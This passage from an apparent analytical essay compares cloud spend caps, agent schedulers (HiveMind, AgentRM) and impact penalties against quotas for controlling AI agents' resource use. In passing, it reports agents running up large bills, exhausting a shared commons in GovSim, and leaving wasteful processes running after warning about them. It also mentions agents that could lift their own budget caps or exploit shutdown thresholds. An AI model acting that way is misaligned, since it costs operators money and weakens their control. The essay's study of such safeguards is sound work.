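Google Cloud and AWS both introduced hard caps in 2026. Google Cloud announced a private trial in April (McMullin and Gupta, 2026) and opened its caps to the public in July (Nambi, 2026, *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*). They were generally available by November, with automatic monthly resets, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026). AWS announced its spend limits on 16 September but has released them to only some customers. The details below come from Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* and from AWS.

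| | Google Cloud spend cap | AWS spend limit |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | One service in one project | A whole project |
| Amount | The customer chooses | At least $20, or AWS's estimate of likely spending if that is higher |
| At the limit | Blocks new requests and lets current ones finish | Stops everything in the project |
| What still costs money | Storage and machines that are already running | AWS describes the limit as the most a customer will pay |
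| Overrun caused by delay | The customer pays | AWS apparently absorbs it |
| How work resumes | By itself next month, or when the customer lifts the cap | When the customer raises the limit |

Google speeds up its caps by estimating costs from list prices instead of waiting for the bill. Nambi says that caps on AI services take effect within minutes. A five-minute delay would have cost the accounting agent's owner about $4,200, far less than $50,000. Because the estimate ignores discounts, a customer who pays less than the list price will reach the cap before actually spending that much.

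Google's spending caps cover only a few services. Google's documentation and InfoQ list four, two for using its AI models and two for running short-lived programs. Aleinikov (2026), in *Google Cloud Budget Spend Caps*, counts six in mid-November and warns that the caps don't stop other costs, such as those of Google's service for running large groups of machines.

Once a customer lifts a Google cap, it won't take effect again that month unless they also raise the amount. An engineer who lifts a cap to restore a service may therefore leave it uncapped for the rest of the month. An agent with permission to manage budgets could lift the cap itself, so the operator should withhold that permission.

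AWS bases the minimum spending limit that customers can set partly on their previous month's spending, so that they are unlikely to hit the limit by accident. A shop whose agent wasted $5,000 in October might therefore be unable to set a $500 limit for November.

AWS also offers optional controls that can stop a project from starting anything new about seven days before it would reach its limit. At five days AWS can pause idle machines, and at four days it can pause the most expensive active ones. These controls suit spending that rises gradually over weeks, but there is no such warning when an agent uses up a month's money in an hour.

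Some of these safeguards are also destructive. AWS stops the charges for reserved model capacity by deleting the reservation, along with any custom model the customer had trained on it. The customer then has to train the model again. If a project reaches its limit and the customer does nothing for 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the project's data. A safeguard against one kind of loss can cause the irreversible damage that impact penalties were designed to prevent.

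### Should caps be the default?

In *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, Willison (2026) argues that every service that charges by use should have a hard cap by default, and that customers should have to tick a box accepting the risk to remove it. Agents make it easy for inexperienced people to start things that cost money, and a warning email sent at midnight doesn't help someone who is asleep. Willison would also like agents to recommend services with hard caps to beginners.

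The main objection to a spending cap is that it can shut down a live service. *The Sky's the Limit* (2023), which discusses the case for limits on AWS, adds that a business may need to spend more than it planned if it is growing or has a sudden surge of visitors. Staff would also have to keep watching the limit, and might use too little of AWS for fear of reaching it. Willison replies that most businesses and individuals would prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000.

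That is a guess, though a plausible one for individuals and small firms. A large retailer might lose more than $10,000 in an hour of downtime. A cap also makes it easy for an attacker to close a shop by sending enough costly requests to use up the month's money. Without a cap, the same attack would run up a bill but leave the site open.

Giving the agent and the website separate caps removes much of the conflict. InfoQ advises giving each agent its own account for a similar reason. If the shop's reporting agent reaches its cap, the report is late, but customers can still buy things. The objection still applies when the agent is the live service, as with a customer chatbot. Even then, a default cap seems right, because the people most likely to need one don't know to ask for it, and a large retailer can opt out.

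### Scheduling agents like programs on a computer

An operating system controls which program may use the processor and for how long. Two research projects from 2026 apply the same scheduling methods to agents.

HiveMind came out of a failed run of coding agents. On 15 April 2026, Agyemang and colleagues started 11 agents at once on the same Anthropic account. Three stopped when their connections failed, after using about 45,000 tokens each. The researchers believe all 11 would have finished if they had started five seconds apart.

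Besides its queue, retries and circuit breaker, HiveMind gives each agent a token budget. It warns the agent at 85% of the budget, and at 100% it saves the agent's state and stops it. It can also put urgent tasks first and, among equally urgent ones, those expected to use the fewest tokens.

The researchers tested it with simulated agents and a simulated model provider. Each agent made a series of calls and stopped at the first error it couldn't recover from. In some tests, the provider also produced random errors.

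| Agents | Requests allowed per minute | Random errors | Agents that failed without HiveMind | With HiveMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | none | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 50 | none | 100% | 10% |
| 20 | 50 | none | 100% | 10% |
| 50 | 50 | none | 100% | 0% |
| 11 | 60 | 13% | 73% | 18% |
| 20 | 20 | 15% | 100% | 10% |
| 10, with sudden delays | 60 | none | 100% | 0% |

The agents took longer with HiveMind, since most of those without it stopped early by dying.

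To find out which parts mattered, the researchers switched them off one at a time in the test with 11 agents. Without retries, 64% of the agents failed. One agent failed without the adjustment for slow responses, and none failed when either the queue or the tracking of rate limits was off. With only the queue on, 82% failed. The full version had no failures this time, but two agents had failed in the main test of the same scenario, so a difference of one or two agents means little.

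Retrying evidently matters most, but the agents without HiveMind never retried, and ordinary software often does. Agyemang and colleagues argue that agents retrying separately would cause a thundering herd. That is likely, but they report no test comparing HiveMind with such agents. They also tried HiveMind with a small real model running on two local servers. No agent failed with or without it, because those servers already queued requests, so this test shows only that HiveMind adds very little delay. HiveMind still needs a trial on a real commercial service.

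AgentRM (She) concentrates on slots, the number of tasks a system can run at once. It keeps three queues, for user messages, tasks started by agents, and background work. A long-running task moves to a lower-priority queue, and AgentRM periodically moves waiting tasks back up so that none waits forever. Every five seconds it looks for tasks that have been stuck for more than 30 seconds, retries them once, and ends them if they fail again.

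She compared AgentRM with three simpler methods on five simulated workloads. The table gives the results for AgentRM and for serving tasks in order of arrival. Response times are 95th percentiles.

| Workload | Response time, in order of arrival | AgentRM | Tasks finished per minute, in order of arrival | AgentRM | Stuck tasks, in order of arrival | AgentRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 70 s | 4.5 s | 5.6 | 5.6 | 1 | 0 |
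| Heavy | 640 s | 323 s | 14.6 | 24.5 | 29 | 7 |
| Sudden burst | 50 s | 47 s | 31.8 | 31.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Many faults | 563 s | 78 s | 4.1 | 11.0 | 20 | 5 |
| Faults in waves | 90 s | 43 s | 13.0 | 14.4 | 15 | 4 |

According to the paper's summary, AgentRM cut response times by 86% and raised the number of finished tasks by 168%. Both figures come from the workload with many faults. The summary also says that AgentRM eliminated stuck tasks, but 7 of 29 stuck tasks remained under the heavy workload. Under that workload, 269 of the 280 tasks were still delayed by more than 30 seconds, because better scheduling can't create capacity.

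AgentRM's advantage may come mostly from giving up on stuck tasks. Under the other methods, a stuck task held its slot for 34 to 122 seconds on average. A method that put urgent tasks first but left stuck ones alone did no better on the normal workload than serving tasks in order of arrival. A simple time limit might have achieved much of the improvement without queues. The simulation also assumes that a stuck task has a 50% chance of succeeding on its second try, which accounts for many of the recoveries. Fewer tasks would recover if most faults were permanent, like the damaged record in the accounting case.

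### What limits miss

A limit controls only the resource it counts. A cap on the DN42 agent's model tokens would not have covered the machines the agent rented through a tool, which accounted for almost the whole bill. No limit on model calls would have prevented the crash in one of She's examples, where a coding agent's test run used 6.3 gigabytes of memory and brought down the program that managed all the agents, losing everyone's sessions.

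Some resources have no meter, such as the DN42 members' time and the attention of anyone who has to answer an agent's emails. HiveMind doesn't control what agents do with files, as Agyemang and colleagues acknowledge, so two of its agents can still overwrite each other's work. An operator can add a limit for each of these, but only after thinking of it.

A fixed share can also leave a resource idle while somebody waits for it. With two connections each, the 20 agents never harm the website, but an agent working alone at four in the morning would still take 50 minutes over its report while 98 connections sat unused. AgentRM deals with this by lending unused capacity to less urgent tasks, but getting it back can take time. If an agent borrows the website's connections for five-minute queries and customers arrive early, the customers wait up to five minutes unless the database cuts the queries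 off. AWS's separate infrastructure avoids this delay by never lending capacity, so operators have to choose between wasted capacity and an occasional delay.

Cutting an agent off causes problems of its own. Google lets current requests finish, but an agent's task usually consists of many requests, so a cap can still interrupt it. Suppose an accounting agent takes $500 out of one account and reaches its cap before adding it to another. A database can prevent this if the programmer groups the two changes so that either both happen or neither does. But it can't undo an email the agent has already sent or an order it has placed with a supplier. HiveMind's saved state helps the agent resume if somebody gives it more budget. Stopping the agent also doesn't stop what it has started. If a token budget had shut down the DN42 agent on its first afternoon, its servers would have kept running, and running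 up charges, until somebody noticed them.

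## Penalties and quotas compared

A quota limits how much of a resource an agent can use. A penalty works more like a price, because each extra connection reduces the agent's reward and the agent decides whether the connection is worth that loss. Economists have compared prices with fixed quantities for decades, mostly for problems such as pollution, and their results apply fairly well to the shop's pool of 100 connections.

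Some penalties are not much like prices, because a price has to rise with use. The penalty from relative reachability was the same for one connection as for a hundred, and the penalty from attainable utility preservation, with rewards A and B, rose only in steps. A penalty for harm to the website comes closest to a price.

### A limit and its price

A constrained decision process is a Markov decision process with a limit added. The agent maximises its reward for the task while keeping its use of something within a set amount. For the shop, this could mean maximising the average reward from sales reports while using at most 40 connections on average. A common way to solve such a problem is to turn the limit into a penalty, so that the agent maximises

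task reward − λ × (connections in use − 40)

λ is a Lagrange multiplier. The 40 doesn't affect the agent's choice, since it changes the total by the same amount whatever the agent does. The agent therefore behaves as if each connection it uses lowers the total by λ. This is the usual form of an impact penalty, except that it penalizes use instead of impact.

Suppose the agent's xth connection is worth 60 − x dollars to the shop, so that the 10th is worth $50 and the 40th $20. A cap of 40 connections stops the agent at 40. A penalty of $20 per connection does the same, because the 41st connection would be worth only $19. The right penalty λ is therefore the value of the last connection that the cap allows.

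*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the best multiplier gives the same total as the original problem, as long as some behaviour satisfies the limit with room to spare. But the agent's behaviour can still differ. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in another. No fixed set of weights ensures this behaviour.

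The same thing can happen at the shop if an agent earns $1 for every minute it spends querying the database and may do so in at most 30% of minutes. The agent always queries if the penalty is below $1 a minute and never does if it is higher. At exactly $1, it has no reason to prefer any amount of querying. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by adjusting λ while the agent runs, much as Overman and Bayati do, and prove that the agent's long-run average then stays within the limit.

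A limit on average use does little to protect a website, though, because an agent that takes all 100 connections 40% of the time and none otherwise uses only 40 on average. A maximum set in the database applies at every moment.

A designer can also penalise only the use above the limit. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that this penalty gives the same best solutions as the limit, as long as it is at least as large as the Lagrange multiplier. In the example, charging $20 or more for each connection above 40 keeps the agent at 40, whereas charging $30 for every connection would leave it with only 30. This makes λ much easier to choose, but the penalty is then more or less a quota, because the designer has to supply the number 40.

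### When the operator doesn't know what a connection is worth

The right λ depends on how the agent's surroundings respond to it, which the operator often doesn't know. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, showed that a planner with complete knowledge can get the same result from either method, but that the two differ under this kind of uncertainty. A fixed price lets the quantity vary, while a fixed quantity stays the same even when more or less would be better.

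Suppose the xth connection is worth a − x dollars, where a is equally likely to be 50 or 70, depending on how urgent the report is. The agent knows a, but the operator doesn't. The website loses money when the agent takes more than 40 connections. The operator can set either a cap of 40 connections or a penalty of $20 per connection, which would lead the agent to take 40 if a were at its average of 60.

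With the cap, the agent takes 40 connections for every report. The shop gains $1,200 from an ordinary report and $2,000 from an urgent one, an average of $1,600. With the penalty, the agent takes 30 connections for an ordinary report and 50 for an urgent one. The shop gains $1,050 or $2,250, an average of $1,650 before subtracting any harm to the website. The penalty is only a number in the agent's reward, so the shop doesn't pay it. The extra $50 comes from letting the agent use more connections when the report is urgent, but this means it takes ten too many half the time.

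| Harm from each connection above 40 | Average gain with a cap of 40 | With a penalty of $20 | With no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $1,600 | $1,400 | $850 |
| $10 | $1,600 | $1,600 | $1,650 |
| $5 | $1,600 | $1,625 | $1,750 |

When the harm is only $5, the shop does better with no limit than with the target of 40, which was a poor choice. A cap of 65 would yield $1,756 and a penalty of $5 would yield $1,762, so picking a good number matters far more than whether the shop uses a cap or a penalty. When the harm is $50, the choice between them matters a great deal, because even the best penalty, $25 per connection, yields only $1,412.

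Weitzman derives a general formula for cases where the harm grows smoothly. In terms of the shop,

average advantage of a price over a quota = σ² × (s − h) / (2s²)

where σ² is the variance in what a connection is worth to the agent, s is how fast that value falls with each extra connection, and h is how fast the harm from each extra connection grows. In the example σ² is 100 and s is 1, so the advantage is $50 × (1 − h). If every extra connection does the same harm as the one before, h is 0 and the price is $50 better. If each does $3 more harm than the one before, the quota is $100 better.

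Uncertainty about the harm doesn't appear in the formula because it affects penalties and quotas equally. It does matter if the agent and the website tend to need more connections at the same times. In the weeks before Christmas, for example, reports may be most urgent when the website is busiest. A penalty would then let the agent take the most connections when the website can least spare them, which makes a quota more attractive.

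### Pools that fail and services that slow down

A quota is better when a small excess does great harm. Weitzman's example is a rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price for flights might attract too few, which would be a disaster, so ordering the right number directly is better. A database pool is similar, since the website loses nothing when the agent takes its 40th connection but may lose a customer when it takes the 41st.

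A price is better than a quota when a service slows gradually, because each extra request delays everyone else a little and urgent work should still get through. But the price has to change with the load. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a flat price per token can't reflect congestion, because two requests of the same length can cause very different delays depending on when they arrive.

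Companies that rent language models often face an abrupt limit even if the provider's servers slow down gradually. According to *Dispatch Control for Priority-Based, Multi-Tenant Workflows under Multi-Resource External Rate Limits* (2026), providers set hard caps on both requests and tokens. Teams that share an account can therefore divide the allowance badly if they count only requests.

The paper measures the division by dominant-resource fairness, which compares each user's share of whichever resource that user needs most. Suppose a provider allows 60 requests and 300,000 tokens a minute. One team's requests use 1,000 tokens each, and another's use 20,000. If each team got 30 requests, the second team alone would need twice the token allowance. A fair split gives the first team 48 requests, which is 80% of the requests, and the second team 12 requests, which use 80% of the tokens.

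Prices also work better with many users whose needs vary independently, because high and low demand partly cancel out. Suppose a price leads each of 20 agents to take one or three connections with equal probability, for an average total of 40. If their needs vary independently, the total exceeds 40 by an average of only 1.8 connections, counting days at or below 40 as zero. If their needs all rise and fall together, the total is either 20 or 60, and the average excess is 10. This may be common among agents that run on the same model or all have reports due at the end of the month.

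### What each method requires

A quota needs a meter, a limit, and a place where software can refuse a request. An impact penalty needs a model of how the agent's actions affect the world, a baseline, and a value for λ. The operator must also be able to influence the agent's choices, either by training the model or by ranking its proposed actions. Attainable utility preservation needs auxiliary rewards as well. Turner and colleagues had their agents act at random for the first 4,000 training episodes to learn the effects of their actions. Operators would not allow this on a live database.

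Penalties and quotas both require the operator to know roughly what other users need. Weitzman argues that finding the right price takes exactly the same information as finding the right quantity, although many people believe prices need less. The shop has to learn that the website needs 60 connections whichever method it uses. The quota is otherwise simpler, and an operator who gets the number wrong can correct one setting.

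Metering an agent can still be difficult. Microsoft notes that most tools count individual requests, while one run of an agent may include retries, helper agents and several accounts. Its cost-control system, TokenOps, labels every request with the run it belongs to.

Whether a quota holds also depends on when the software deducts the cost of each call. Suppose an agent has $10 left and starts ten calls at once, each costing up to $3.30. If the software only checks the balance before each call, all ten can pass and the agent can spend $33. *Agent libOS* (2026) avoids this by reserving the maximum cost before a call and settling the actual cost afterwards, so only three calls would go ahead. It also charges a helper agent's calls to the agents that started it, so an agent can't escape its budget by creating helpers.

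Turner and colleagues decided against relying on constrained decision processes because a designer can't be expected to specify every relevant constraint. That objection is good for a robot in a house full of breakable objects, but much weaker for connections, tokens and money, which operators already know are limited.

### Restraint without enforcement

A penalty built into one agent restrains only that agent. In their August 2026 framework on multi-agent risks, Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint fails when several organisations share a resource, because an organisation with careful agents soon loses out to others whose agents take more. They conclude that the shared system has to enforce the rules.

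Suppose 16 of the 20 agents at the shop have a penalty that keeps them to two connections each, and the other four have no penalty. The 16 hold 32 connections and the four take the remaining 68, so the website still gets nothing. The four finish in about six minutes, while the 16 need 50. An operator who compared these times would be tempted to remove the penalty. If the database capped the agents at 40 connections as a group, the website would keep its 60 however the agents behaved.

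Reid and colleagues cite simulations called GovSim, in which language models shared a fishery, a pasture or an environment they could pollute. With neutral instructions, the models usually exhausted the resource quickly even though they could have sustained it. Reid and colleagues also warn that an agent may take more when it sees others doing so. Research on human commons suggests that monitoring, enforceable quotas and gradually increasing sanctions can prevent overuse.

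The argument is strongest when competing organisations run the agents, because a shop that runs all 20 agents can give each of them the same penalty. Partial restraint can also help a service that slows gradually, since the total load falls by a quarter if half the agents halve their requests. But that benefit disappears if the other agents increase theirs.

Companies can each set rules for agents that use the same service. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, finds that when several regulators act strategically and their uncertainties are independent, each can still use the original test to choose between penalties and quotas. Whichever they choose, someone has to enforce it.

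Enforcement is hardest on the open internet, where nobody governs all the agents. Per-user limits fail if one operator can pose as thousands of users, as may have happened at SourceHut. Reid and colleagues suggest tying each agent's identity to a verified person or organisation, but many agents currently have no verifiable identity.

### Verdicts on the recorded incidents

The verdicts in the table are inferences, because nobody has rerun these incidents with the proposed safeguards. "Penalty on options" covers both relative reachability and attainable utility preservation.

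| Case | Penalty on options | Penalty for harm to others | Cautious rule | Quota or cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DN42, the bill | Perhaps, if the agent could predict the bill | Only if it counted the operator's money | Copying careful engineers: probably. Asking: no, the operator had agreed | Yes, a ban on large machines and a limit on their number |
| DN42, the proposed scan | No, bandwidth is renewable | Yes, if the agent knew how slow members' connections were | Probably, if it copied members' own scans | Yes, if the limit was low enough |
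| Accounting agent | For the bill, probably, if it counted money and updated after each call | Unclear, since the cause of the disruption is unknown | Asking: perhaps. Copying: no, each retry was ordinary | Yes for the bill, perhaps not for the disruption |
| artlu's retries | No, the surrounding software made them | No, for the same reason | No, for the same reason | Yes, the daily allowance with no paid account behind it |
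| *Agents of Chaos*, loops | No, they used little and the agents could stop them | Probably not, the harm was small | Perhaps, a rule that every process needs an end | A time limit: yes. A token budget: probably not |
| *Agents of Chaos*, storage | No, the emails arrived whatever the agent did | Perhaps, by giving the agent a reason to warn its owner | Yes, if it had to ask before accepting large files | Yes, a storage limit for each sender |
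| Wikimedia | No, bandwidth is renewable | Yes, if the crawlers' operators adopted it | Partly, since copying readers would mean requesting cheaper pages | Partly, for crawlers the host can identify |
| SourceHut | No, server capacity is renewable | Yes, if the crawlers' operators adopted it | Yes, on the same condition | Not per address; a limit on costly pages would also affect real users |
| Read the Docs | No, the money belonged to the host | Yes, if the crawler counted the host's costs | Perhaps, a rule against repeated downloads | Yes, a daily limit set by the host |
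| HiveMind's 11 coding agents | No, connections are renewable | Only if each agent could predict the others | Perhaps, a rule to start one at a time | Partly, they also needed to retry |

The quotas look best in this table partly because of hindsight. It is easy to name a cap that would have prevented a known loss, but the operator would have had to choose it beforehand and might have set it too high. Even the lower scanning limit that the DN42 operator proposed afterwards could have filled the slowest members' connections.

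artlu's case shows a limitation of every method that works through the agent's reward. No change to the model's preferences would have stopped retries that the surrounding software made, whereas a limit on the account applies to every program that uses it.

A penalty measured against doing nothing also fails in the storage case. About ten emails with attachments of around 10 megabytes overwhelmed the mail server. They would have arrived even if the agent had been idle, so the penalty doesn't give the agent the reason it needed to intervene or warn its owner.

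The loops show how a token budget can fail. An early version of *Agents of Chaos* reported that the message exchange used about 60,000 tokens. Agyemang and colleagues estimate that one ordinary coding session uses between 50,000 and 500,000, so a budget large enough for normal work might never have stopped the exchange.

The same tests give mixed evidence about how cautious agents are. When a researcher asked an agent to watch its files until nothing changed, it sensibly stopped after about three minutes. After the agent had started two endless processes, the researcher asked about doing the same for ten files. The agent correctly warned that this would waste resources, but then left both processes running and offered to build a larger version.

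### Where a penalty does better

A penalty can cover unmetered resources, such as the DN42 volunteers' time. An agent that gave that time some weight might have read the registration guide first or asked its owner for help. The members' rule that only real people may take part amounts to a quota of zero for agents, including those that would have caused no trouble. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* mentions an agent that had registered correctly about two months earlier and then apparently never connected.

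A penalty can also discourage waste that a cap allows. Suppose an agent with a cap of 40 connections keeps all 40 open all afternoon because reopening them would take a moment, while another agent waits to process refunds. The first agent is within its cap, so the cap doesn't make it close any. A penalty of one cent per connection per minute would cost it $24 an hour, which would give it a good reason to close them. Databases can close idle connections automatically, but that wouldn't help if the agent kept them busy with low-value queries.

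Similarly, a spending cap gives an agent no reason to choose the cheaper of two methods it can afford, but a penalty on spending does.

### A hard cap with a visible price

An operator can combine the two methods by enforcing a hard cap outside the agent and showing the agent a price that rises with congestion. At the shop, the database would refuse to give the agents more than 40 connections in total. A separate program would update the price at short intervals:

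new price = old price + 0.5 × (connections requested − 40)

with a minimum of zero. This is the same idea as the adjustable multiplier of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues.

When the report is urgent, the agent first requests 70 connections, so the price rises from zero to $15. The agent then requests 55, and the price rises to $22.50. The price approaches $30, where the agent requests exactly 40. For an ordinary report, the price approaches $10 instead. The operator doesn't need to know which kind of report it is, and the cap protects the website while the price adjusts. The rule has to count requests instead of connections in use. The cap keeps use from exceeding 40, so a price based on use would never rise.

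With several agents, the price also helps allocate the connections among them. Suppose one agent has an ordinary report and another has an urgent one, and together they may use 40 connections. If each gets 20, the two reports are worth $2,000. At a price of $40, the agent with the ordinary report requests 10 and the other requests 30, and the total value rises to $2,100. Weitzman describes a similar scheme for pollution, in which a government fixes the total and companies trade the right to pollute.

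The penalty should apply for every minute that an agent holds a connection. If it applied only when the agent opened a connection, the agent could open connections at eleven, when the penalty is low, and keep them through the busy period at noon. At night, the operator could raise the cap to 100 and base the penalty on that number, so that an agent working alone could use the whole pool without being penalized.

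Companies already use some of these methods. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* describes discounts for work that can wait and reserved capacity for customers who pay more as approximations of congestion pricing. But Weitzman noted in 1974 that companies almost never allocated their own resources through internal prices, and that Ford and General Motors had tried it and stopped. Software can update prices and make small payments more easily than managers could then, so internal prices may work better for agents.

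Reid and colleagues recommend automatic slowdowns or shutdowns when total use gets too high, with secret thresholds so that agents can't exploit them. A congestion price, by contrast, works only if agents can see it. An operator could publish the price and keep the emergency threshold secret, although agents might eventually infer the threshold from the shutdowns.

Language models may also respond poorly to a price. The agents in *Draining the Energy Commons* ran down their reserve even though they knew that heavy use could reduce later supply. An operator could give each agent a fixed allowance of credits to spend, so that an agent that ignored the price would run out and have to wait. But the operator would have to decide how many credits to allot for each task, and an urgent report could stall if the allowance was too small.
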